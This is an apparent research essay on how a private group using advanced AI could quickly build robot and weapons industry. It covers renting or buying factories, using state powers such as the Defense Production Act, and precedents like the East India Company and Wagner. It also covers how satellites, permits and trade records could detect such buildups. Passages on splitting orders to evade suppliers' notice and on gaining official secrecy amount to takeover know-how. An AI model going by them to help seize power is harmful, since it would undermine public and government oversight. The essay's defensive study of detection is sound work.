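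Choosing a manufacturer can take far longer than three months if nobody has a suitable factory yet. In January 2026 OpenAI invited American companies to propose sites for making consumer devices, robot parts and data centre equipment. OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) schedules vendor selection for March 2027 and the start of joint planning for April 2027, though the company expects to begin some partnerships earlier. OpenAI is planning for the next ten years, so a group in a hurry would probably move faster.

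Unusual products also need more preparation. The contract manufacturer Flex builds computers in California for Cerebras, which designs AI chips the size of a dinner plate. Flex's engineers had to develop special tools, test stations and assembly methods for them, according to Evertiq's *Flex and Cerebras scale AI supercomputer production in California* (2026). The two companies now expect capacity to grow about sevenfold through 2026. Flex is adding the production lines, floor space and staff, so renting also gives the customer access to the supplier's ability to expand.

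The customer usually pays for and owns the tooling in the manufacturer's building. Apple, for example, counts equipment at its suppliers' sites among its own assets. The manufacturer owns the building and the general-purpose machines. It often buys the parts too, but the customer bears much of the risk. Apple typically commits to buying the parts and labour it expects to need for up to 150 days, and it sets money aside for cancellation fees in case it has ordered too much.

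The customer keeps the design, but the manufacturer's staff learn which settings and habits make the line run well. A customer that leaves can take its moulds, but it has to teach the next manufacturer much of what the first one's staff knew. Renting a factory therefore avoids the problem of tacit knowledge only as long as the people who have that knowledge are willing to help.

### What a robot company can rent

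In February 2025, the robot maker Apptronik had just over 150 employees and chose Jabil, a contract manufacturer with more than 100 sites around the world, to build its Apollo humanoid. Apptronik and Jabil (2025) said that Jabil would buy the parts, manage the stock and build the robots. Apptronik could hardly have staffed this work itself. The companies also said that Jabil would test new robots by giving them simple jobs in its own factories, including on the lines that make Apollo.

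The results have come more slowly than the announcement suggested. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), the logistics company GXO agreed in November 2026 to use up to 1,000 Apollo robots in its warehouses over four years, or at most 250 a year on average, if trials succeed. That condition suggests that the robots' abilities limit the order more than Jabil's capacity does, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a contract manufacturer could make a humanoid that worked well.

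Floor space is unlikely to be the obstacle. From Agility's plans for RoboFab, Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory can make about 0.09 robots per square foot per year, close to the figure for cars. A group that wanted 100,000 humanoids a year would need

100,000 / 0.09 = 1.1 million square feet,

which is a little over a third of Ford's Louisville plant. A large contract manufacturer might well find that much space across several sites. It would have more trouble finding enough reducers, and renting an assembly line does nothing to increase the supply of those.

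OpenAI is already publicly looking for American suppliers of the components that most limit humanoid production. The robotics list in its request for proposals includes strain wave gears, gearboxes, motors and precision bearings.

Foxconn has connections with both AI and robot companies. In November 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that it would tell Foxconn what hardware the AI industry was likely to need, so that Foxconn could design equipment to make at its American plants. OpenAI received early access to the equipment and an option, but no obligation, to buy it. A year later Foxconn led a $201 million investment in Agility, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. The OpenAI arrangement shows that a buyer may have to promise very little at the start, though such an option is worth much less than a reserved place on a production line.

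Tesla has taken the opposite approach and makes Optimus itself. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Musk expects customers could receive robots in 2027. Tesla already had a car plant to convert and long experience of mass production. An AI company has neither, so it would gain more from renting.

### Queues for scarce capacity

A group can rent a factory only if the factory has spare capacity, and those that make the most advanced chips have almost none. Nvidia and Apple design their own chips but have them made by TSMC, a Taiwanese *foundry* (contract chip manufacturer). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's two most advanced processes and its advanced packaging were still in short supply in September 2026, and that Nvidia and Apple dominated the capacity.

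TSMC expects the shortage to get worse in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). According to the same report, its capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. At 7% a year, capacity takes about ten years to double. TSMC is now expanding faster than ever, with nearly 25 construction projects under way. But a plant it announced in October 2026 for Tainan, in southern Taiwan, will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026).

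TSMC therefore now works with customers at least two to three years in advance, the company told investors in earnings call remarks reposted on the forum SemiWiki. Customers need much of that time for design. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says learning to design a complex chip for a new process takes two to three years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*. AI that can lay out a simple processor in 12 hours might eventually shorten the design work a great deal, but the chips would still have to wait for a place on the production line.

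Money gives a buyer less influence than usual when the supplier has more orders than it can fill. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) describes TSMC as increasingly open about its bargaining power. One sign is its talks with Terafab, Elon Musk's project to build a chip plant. TSMC is considering whether it could use some of the plant's capacity. 张 reports that Wei left open who would own the factory but insisted that TSMC would have to run it.

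An established AI company would be better placed than a newcomer because it may already have chips on order. The group could also avoid the queue by using older chips, which are good enough for many robot parts. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei describes demand for older chips as fairly weak, except for a few kinds such as image sensors and power-management chips. Robots need both, but a shortage of some older chips is a much smaller problem than a two-year wait for advanced ones.

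Memory chips are scarce for everyone. IDC reports that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of capacity, according to Android Authority in December 2026. A new customer has to compete for the rest with companies that make phones, computers and cars. An AI company may have reserved some of the committed half for its data centres, but using that memory in robots would leave it with less computing power.

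Manufacturers also set minimum orders, because preparing a line costs about the same however many units it makes. If preparation costs $5 million, it adds $5,000 to the price of each robot in an order of 1,000, but only $50 in an order of 100,000. Minimum orders are therefore a problem for a startup that wants a few hundred robots but hardly matter to a rich group that wants a large fleet.

A more important limit is that a manufacturer can turn down a customer it distrusts, decline to renew a contract or give priority to somebody else. Apple, one of the world's largest buyers, warns its investors that it may be unable to renew supply agreements on similar terms, or at all. A group that frightens its suppliers could rely on them even less. If a government asked suppliers to stop, the group could lose much of what it rents within days.

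### What suppliers know and have to check

The company that does the final assembly has the design files, counts the units, runs the tests and knows where to ship them. It usually also asks for forecasts of future orders and checks that the customer can pay. A company that makes a single part may know only the part's dimensions and material and the number ordered.

Even the final assembler may not learn what the product is for. A humanoid robot built to carry boxes looks the same whether its owner plans to use it in a warehouse or to guard a building against the police, and the owner can change its software after delivery. An assembler is much more likely to recognise a weapon than to suspect that general-purpose robots will be misused.

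The law treats weapons production very differently from civilian production. In the United States, a company that makes military weapons or parts specially designed for them has to register with the State Department, even if it never exports anything. Sending technical drawings for these products to a factory abroad counts as an export and normally requires a licence. An unregistered contract manufacturer has strong reasons to refuse such work, since its managers could go to prison. A group that wanted to rent weapons production would have to approach the few companies allowed to do it, and these deal with the government all the time.

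Whether dual-use goods need an export licence depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use. The Commerce Department advises exporters to look for warning signs, such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for or whose business has no obvious need for it. These checks mainly apply when goods or designs leave the country. An American company that orders ordinary motors from an American supplier usually needs no licence, so export controls would do little to reveal a group that bought and used everything at home.

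When a buyer splits a large order among many suppliers, each supplier may know only about its own part. Companies often split orders for innocent reasons, such as to keep a new product from competitors or to avoid depending on one factory. But a supplier that knows only its own part can honestly see nothing wrong, as a Malaysian firm said of the centrifuge parts it made for A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network.

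The remedy is to make sure that somebody can put the pieces together. Suppliers of sensitive parts can ask who the final user is and report doubtful answers to an authority that hears from all of them. Even a small chance of a report from each supplier adds up. If there are n suppliers and each independently has a probability q of reporting its suspicions, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

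If each of 30 suppliers independently has a 1% chance of making a report, the chance that at least one does is 26%. If each has a 5% chance, it rises to 79%. The suppliers' decisions are not independent, because one convincing cover story could reassure all of them. The calculation still suggests that modest improvements in reporting could make a large difference, particularly if the authority compares reports that seem harmless on their own.

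Monitoring orders for scarce parts would be a simpler check. Only a limited number of companies make precision reducers, whereas thousands sell screws. If reducer makers had to report unusually large orders and the final customer's name, an authority could add up a group's orders even if the group had spread them across every supplier. Records of which parts went into which product would also help. OpenAI already asks prospective manufacturers to have systems that keep such records, for ordinary quality control.

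It remains unclear what a government should do about a legal order for 100,000 robots. A rule based on declared purpose would probably allow it. Forethought's proposal to base oversight on what machinery could produce would at least give officials a reason to ask questions before delivery.

### Buying a manufacturer

A group that doesn't want to depend on a supplier's goodwill could buy the supplier. The group would get the buildings, machines, power connection, permits and staff all at once. If the firm already makes something close to what the group wants, production could continue from the day of the sale.

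Buying a factory takes months. Foxconn agreed in November 2021 to pay $230 million for a former General Motors car plant in Lordstown, Ohio, and took ownership in May 2022. Six months is quick for acquiring a large car plant with a working power supply, but owning one does not guarantee a product that works. Foxconn planned to build electric vehicles there for other companies, and its first customer produced only a few dozen trucks before going bankrupt in 2023.

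An established robot maker costs more. In October 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced that it would buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB, one of the largest makers of industrial robots, for about $5.4 billion. It expected to complete the purchase in mid-to-late 2026, after regulators in several regions approved it. A leading AI company could plausibly afford such a deal, but it might have to wait most of a year to complete it, and everyone in the industry would know about it.

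Officials have two main chances to object to a purchase. In the United States, the parties to most deals worth more than roughly $130 million must notify the competition authorities and usually wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the wait can be many months longer. Their job is to protect competition, so they might readily approve the sale of a robot factory to an AI company that had never made robots.

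A review of foreign investment is more relevant, because it considers national security. The American process allows 45 days for a first review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for a decision by the president, or 105 days in all. But it applies only to foreign buyers, so an American group buying an American factory would not face it. To buy a reducer maker in Germany or Japan, the same group would probably have to satisfy the authorities there. Buying one of the leading Chinese humanoid companies would be harder still. A domestic buyer therefore faces less scrutiny of its intentions than a foreign one, which is a weakness in the rules if the danger comes from inside the country.

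The buyer also needs the staff to stay. Experienced engineers can resign when a new owner arrives, taking with them the tacit knowledge that made the firm worth buying. High pay would keep many of them, but those who come to dislike the owner's plans would be more likely to leave and to tell outsiders about them.

Some arrangements fall between renting and buying. In October 2026, Jabil and the Indian company Adani signed a non-binding agreement to form an equally owned joint venture that would make AI servers and other data centre equipment in India, according to Evertiq's *Jabil and Adani plan 50:50 joint venture for AI hardware in India* (2026). A company can also own a plant that another company runs. Parameter's *Foxconn partners with OpenAI for multi billion dollar US AI manufacturing push* reports that Foxconn runs a server plant owned by SoftBank. Such an owner can decide what the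 plant is used for but still depends on the operator's workers for production.

### What a group can rent and what it can't

How much of the industrial delay a group can avoid by renting depends on what it needs.

| Asset | Can the group rent it? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics and final assembly | Yes | The assembler sees the whole product |
| Machining and moulding | Yes | Tooling takes months |
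| Capacity to make reducers | In part | World output is small |
| Advanced chips and memory | In part | Other customers have reserved most of the capacity |
| Large power supplies | Rarely | Generators and grid connections are scarce |
| Armed force | Hardly at all | It needs weapons licences and willing people |

The first two rows cover most of the work of making a robot, so the two years or more that a new Western factory takes overstate the delay. A rich group with a finished design could probably have a rented line working in about a year, or somewhat less with good AI. It could then make robots only as fast as its suppliers could deliver reducers and chips.

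Power is harder to rent because a large supply has to be available at the site. xAI did it with trailer-mounted turbines, but few companies have hundreds of megawatts of spare generators. A group that rents assembly avoids most of this problem because the contract manufacturer already has electricity. The group would still need a large power supply if it wanted its own smelters, chip plants or very large data centres.

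Private security companies hire out armed guards, but a government can withdraw the companies' licences, and the guards can refuse an order to attack the state. A few hundred guards could protect a factory from thieves but would lose to a national army. To get a larger armed force, a private group would have to make weapons that need few people, or gain control of forces that a state has already paid for.

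## What a state can do that a private group cannot

A private group can rent or buy a factory only if the owner agrees, but a government can sometimes act without the owner's agreement. This removes delays that offering more money would not. The table compares what each can do under American law.

| Power | What the state can do | Nearest private equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Requisition | Take goods or factories and pay afterwards, if a law allows it | Offer the owner more money |
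| Priority orders | Make suppliers fill its orders first | Pay extra for faster delivery |
| Compulsory land purchase | Take land and settle the price later | Buy from willing owners |
| Exemption from permits | Waive some rules for its own sites | Look for gaps in the rules, as xAI did |
| Conscription | Draft people, if Congress votes for it | Hire people, who can resign |
| Official secrecy | Classify the work and prosecute leaks | Ask staff to sign confidentiality agreements |
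| Weapons | Own and use most kinds, but not biological or chemical weapons, which treaties ban | Make some under licence, mostly for governments |

The state has limits too. It needs legal authority to take property, and it must pay fair compensation. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no such authority, and the owners got the mills back. These powers also do little to shorten physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to cure.

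### The Defense Production Act

The power to give priority orders comes mainly from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The original act also let the president requisition materials and fix wages and prices (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*), but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953.

The remaining powers work mostly through priority ratings. A government agency attaches a rating to an order, say for missiles. If the missile maker can't meet all its delivery dates, it has to fill the rated order first, and the law protects it if it then fails to fill an ordinary order. The company also passes the rating to its suppliers, who pass it to theirs. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's auditors, counts more than 2.5 million ratings from 2018 to 2024. The Defense Department issued 84% of them, because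 it puts one on every procurement contract.

A rating moves the buyer up the queue but does not increase the supplier's output. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than ten companies with ratings competed for the same scarce fabric for masks and ventilators. Ratings also bind only companies in the United States, so they are less useful for imported parts such as Chinese reducers.

The president can go further and control who receives scarce goods, or make companies accept contracts they don't want. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls these broader powers largely untested. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the government had an arguable case for removing those limits from the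 contract, but a weaker one for making Anthropic retrain its model. Anthropic could have complied under protest and asked a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days.

By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat. According to Lawfare, it instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. A state can hurt an AI company by refusing to buy from it, but this does not give the state control of the company's systems.

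The act is also temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) gives December 2026 as the next expiry date.

### The Manhattan Project

The American government had much broader powers during the Second World War, and the Manhattan Project used most of them. The project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, according to Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history, *The New World* (1962). That is roughly $35 billion in today's money. It was about 0.8% of a year's national output, and the same share today would be about $250 billion. The 130,000 people the project employed at its peak worked mainly at three sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium,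 and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and built the bombs.

The US government acquired land for the Manhattan Project very quickly. It approved the purchase of about 56,000 acres at Oak Ridge on 29 September 1942, and a condemnation order took effect on 7 October. About 1,000 families had to leave. At Hanford, builders completed the first large reactor in about a year, and officials were still settling with landowners in December 1946, more than two years after it had started up. A private buyer would have had to finish those negotiations before breaking ground.

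The Second War Powers Act of 1942 widened the military's power to condemn property and let the president put military contracts ahead of private ones. Within days of taking charge of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves had permission to use the highest priority rating when necessary. When copper ran short, the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. The Army also assigned it several thousand soldiers with technical training, many of them draftees.

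Official secrecy allowed all this to happen with little public discussion. The wartime censorship office asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and the War Department hid the cost from most of Congress. A private employer could have made the same request of editors, but they would have had no patriotic reason to agree.

The state still needed private industry. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and initially ran the Hanford plant in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government provided the money and legal powers, while DuPont provided experience in building large plants.

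### What private firms can spend

Private firms now spend far more than the Manhattan Project did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gives the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, in that order, as

220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion.

The figures for Alphabet and Meta are upper limits. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined annual capital spending at $720 to $740 billion, up from just over $640 billion in January. At the top of this range, the companies spend as much every 17 days as the entire Manhattan Project cost. The government's investments in industry under the DPA came to about $3.2 billion over seven years, which is less than two days of the companies' spending.

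Lack of money is therefore unlikely to stop a group based in one of these companies. But most of this money goes on data centres and chips, and managers can't redirect it to robots or weapons without many people noticing. Others can also cut off the money or refuse to sell to the group.

**Investors and lenders.** Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in, so they may need to borrow more or sell shares. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because of worries about this spending. Investors who can't see how a project will make money might refuse to fund it. This would be less of an obstacle for a group whose AI already earned large profits.

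A company's directors can refuse to approve a plan or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors objected, and he was back within a week. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so the board is a much weaker check.

Microsoft recently cut its planned spending by $5 billion because its suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and it couldn't make them go faster even though it had the money.

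**Courts.** A judge can order a company to stop work and hold its managers in contempt if they carry on. Court action can be slow, though. xAI ran its turbines for more than a year before a judge ruled on whether they were exempt.

These checks work best against a company with outside shareholders and a reputation to protect. A few founders with voting control, plenty of cash and completed factories would have much less to fear from the first three.

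### Do authoritarian states have an advantage?

If legal powers save time, governments with fewer limits on those powers might industrialise faster. On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. Such a regime could then achieve industrial dominance even if a rival built human-level AI first. They also suggest that a country with twice its rival's output might gain the equivalent of a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

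A regime that can hold down consumption can put more into factories. In Binder's growth figures, output takes nearly twice as long to double if people consume part of it. Cambridge Blog's *Authoritarianism a force unchained* (2022) attributes China's rapid growth largely to adding capital and labour while suppressing domestic consumption. An authoritarian government can also override people who don't want a power line near their homes.

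The common objection that autocracies are bad at innovation would matter less if AI did most of the inventing. A listener argues in the podcast's comments that even a superhuman planner might struggle to find out what people want without prices to reveal it. This problem seems serious for an economy that serves consumers, but less so for one built mainly to make more robots.

Democracies can probably use many of the same powers as authoritarian states when they feel threatened. The United States took land, rationed materials and drafted millions of people during the Second World War, and remained a democracy. An authoritarian state can do these things in peacetime, before its rivals agree that there is an emergency, so its main advantage may be a head start. If industry can double every year, even a one-year head start could matter a great deal.

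Power without opposition also makes it easier to carry out bad plans. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, officials had peasants smelt iron in backyard furnaces. Much of the metal was useless, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Better advice from AI might prevent such mistakes, but only if the leader listened.

### Two private armies

Private groups have occasionally built large armies, usually with a lot of help from a state. The East India Company started in 1600 with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. It came to own warehouses, forts and arsenals, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian. It is the nearest precedent for a private group conquering a country, although it did not rely on a technology it had invented.

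The Crown gave the East India Company its monopoly and its right to wage war, and the Royal Navy and British regiments fought alongside its troops. The company became much more independent after 1765, when the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It used the taxes to pay for soldiers, who conquered more land for it to tax.

Britain took almost a century to end this independence. The company ran short of cash in 1772 and asked the government for a loan, and Parliament began regulating it the next year. A government board took charge of its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended its trade monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and the Crown took over its territory and army in 1858, after a large part of that army rebelled. This took so long partly because India was months away by ship and many members of Parliament owned shares in the company.

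The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, lost its independence in about two months. Wagner had mining interests in Africa and, by an American estimate, 50,000 fighters in Ukraine in early 2023. About 40,000 of them were convicts the state had let it recruit from prisons. The state also supplied heavy weapons and ammunition. President Putin later said the state had paid about 86 billion roubles (about $1 billion) for a year of Wagner's wages and bonuses.

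In June 2023 the defence ministry told Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it. Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow but called it back within a day. Wagner handed over its heavy weapons in July, Prigozhin died in a plane crash in August, and the state absorbed much of the organisation.

The biggest difference between Wagner and the East India Company was probably income. Wagner depended on the government it challenged for wages and shells, while the East India Company could pay for its own army in most years. An AI company with large profits would be more like the East India Company in this respect, and if machines did its fighting, it would not need to recruit many soldiers. But the East India Company built its army thousands of miles from London, while a group in California or Texas would have to build one within easy reach of the government that wanted to stop it.

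### A private group with friends in government

A private group could combine Davidson's threat models by winning support from part of a government. The group would bring the AI, money and engineers, and an agency or a president could provide priority ratings, exemptions and a lawful reason to make weapons.

These kinds of help can reinforce each other. Suppose the robot factory from earlier needs a large transformer, which takes 30 months to arrive. In the table, a priority rating is assumed to cut the wait to 14 months, the upper end of the normal range before the pandemic.

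| Government help | Calculation | Months to the end of trial production |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + max(26, 30) + 5 | 39 |
| Exemption from permits | 4 + max(19, 30) + 5 | 39 |
| Priority for the transformer | 4 + max(26, 14) + 5 | 35 |
| Both | 4 + max(19, 14) + 5 | 28 |

The exemption alone saves no time and the rating alone saves four months, but together they save eleven months. Even with both, the group would be slower than if it had bought a closed car plant, so government help matters most for things the group can't buy ready-made.

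The backers would need a legal reason to help, and American law gives presidents a lot of room to find one. President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act for munitions in June 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*) and for oil in October 2026 (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that administrations of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. A project to build robots for the military would easily fit such a definition.

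Secrecy might be even more valuable to the group than speed. If an agency classified the project, workers who talked about it could go to prison, and suppliers would have an innocent explanation for strange orders. Officials elsewhere in government might assume that someone with the right clearance was checking the project.

If only part of the state backs a group, other parts can still object. In the Memphis case, the Justice Department's support was not enough to get the lawsuit against xAI dismissed. Congress can let the DPA expire or refuse to fund a programme, but only if its members know what the money is for. The backers could also change their minds. A group that still depended on them for ammunition and money, as Wagner did, would be easy to cut off. A group that had used their help to finish its factories, secure its own electricity and build a stock of weapons would be much harder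 to stop.

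## What satellites, permits and trade records reveal

A group is easiest to stop before it finishes its factories, so somebody has to notice early. An observer has to find the site, learn its purpose, identify who controls it, and persuade somebody with authority to act. Each task is usually harder than the one before. A large factory is visible in satellite images, but its owner may not decide what the robots will do until after they are built, and the owner's real name may appear only in a private contract. A government that wants to intervene may have to defend its evidence on all of these points in court.

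The best-documented public methods are for data centres, which an AI company needs whatever else it builds.

### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a hint from a news story, a company announcement or another database. For example, the researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked through satellite images of the county. They saw a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

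A data centre can have the same shape as a warehouse, so Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators along the walls, and a substation nearby. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when the land was cleared and when the roofs were completed. Counting the cooling fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

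The fans matter because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the ratio of the whole site's power use to that of its computing equipment. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

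Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and the water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts. Assuming an overhead of 1.1 for this example, the computers can draw 210.5 / 1.1 = 191 megawatts, and the whole building about 191 × 1.2 = 230 megawatts.

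Few estimates are this close. Based on product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. The researchers think 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may do somewhat worse on new sites. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another causes larger errors. The model once gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

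Permits provide a check on power estimates. Data centres normally need an air permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the capacity of each. Turbine permits list the same details for sites that generate their own power. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of 139 to 190 megawatts per building, based on different kinds of evidence, and settled on 147.

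The database's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025, it had 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44%, across 86 sites, for September 2026, and by 3 December the estimate was 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The method also works abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts, based partly on images of its cooling equipment.

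The 46% doesn't measure the chance of finding a secret site, because Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and many of those it leaves out are probably no secret. But most of the sites it does include came with some kind of public hint. The researchers sometimes find others by accident. While studying a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. They acknowledge they will miss sites so obscure that no news story, rumour or database mentions them.

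### What images miss

Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel seems to have been nearing completion only around August, several months after the announcement.

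The same study finds that images are poorly suited to identifying data centres from scratch, since many of the buildings look too generic. Clouds can block the view, and a recent high-resolution image can cost thousands of dollars. Images are more informative during construction, when pictures of the foundations sometimes show how the builders planned to arrange the computers. Little changes outside the building after that, so an observer who starts late can recover only some of the earlier evidence from archived images.

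Small sites are much harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) discusses an image classifier that detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd on a small building, but a one-megawatt site can use the same rooftop units as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

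### Factories look more ordinary

A robot factory would be easy to see in satellite images but hard to recognise. Even free images would show the cleared land and new roof of a million-square-foot plant. But the plant would not need cooling equipment like a data centre's. The Federation of American Scientists advises analysts that a large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. Analysts who followed this advice would dismiss most robot factories as warehouses.

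The Russian drone plant at Yelabuga, also called Alabuga, shows how much satellite images can add once analysts know where to look. Aviation News' *Satellite Imagery Reveals Massive Russian Drone Factory Expansion in Yelabuga* (2026) reports that the think tank CSIS used images to follow the plant's growth from two buildings in 2021 to 116 structures. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Update on Alabuga Shahed 136 Drone Factory* notes that the two main production buildings had much less snow on their roofs than neighbouring buildings. Warm roofs suggest activity inside, but they don't show what a building is used for.

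Leaked documents showed what the buildings were for. In 2023 the institute matched a satellite image of new construction to a leaked floor plan from the Washington Post, according to IranWire's *Progress Reported at Russia's Production Site of Iranian Drones*. Other leaked papers described plans to mass-produce Shahed-136 attack drones there. The use of one building later changed, and available information now suggests it is used for circuit boards and electronics. A change like this can happen without any change outside the building.

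It was harder to find out who was responsible. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga* looked for the company behind the planned Shahed production. It found that Albatross, a Russian drone maker, had announced a factory in the zone and was recruiting, but it could not establish a direct connection to Iran.

Publicity did not stop the plant. The Institute for Science and International Security reported that it was on course to finish its first 6,000 drones one year ahead of schedule. The Russian government wanted the drones, so it had no reason to intervene. A government that found an unwanted plant on its own territory could send inspectors, but they would need to know where to go. People can assemble small drones in workshops that don't look distinctive from outside, so an observer would have to rely on records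 and people to find them.

### Records

Customs and shipping data can reveal flows that no single company reports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling of AI chips, but it doesn't identify the smugglers.

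Tracing individual shipments is much slower. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, combined trade data with procurement records and company registers. It identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. That is around 0.4% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

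Raw trade figures come out fairly quickly. The Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2026) gave totals for December 2025 on 20 January. Interpreting them takes longer, and Epoch AI did not publish its comparison until September 2026. A sudden rise can also have an innocent cause. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan's monthly exports of computer systems to Malaysia more than quadrupled in a year, which could reflect smuggling or new Malaysian data centres.

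Customs data should work well for detecting a robot buildup as long as nearly all humanoids come from China. An American group that imported 100,000 of them would stand out in the monthly totals. If it built its robots in the US from American parts, they would not appear in import records.

**Electricity connections** can give the earliest warning, because a large user may have to apply years before it needs the power. But many applications never lead to a working site. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers request power without firm plans to build. Sites that generate their own electricity may not apply for a connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the off-grid data centre projects state regulators have already approved could power New York City several times over. These projects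 could be missing from the grid queue, but they would appear in the state approvals.

Once a site is running, the utility can see how much electricity it uses. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. A robot factory's electricity use would probably look like that of any other factory.

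Environmental permits are the most productive public record for finding data centres. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* lists state permits for backup generators among its most useful sources. Business Insider collected these permits from every American state and found 1,240 sites, according to *American Data Centers* (2025). Permits can reveal a site before it opens, since Cleanview's list covers planned sites.

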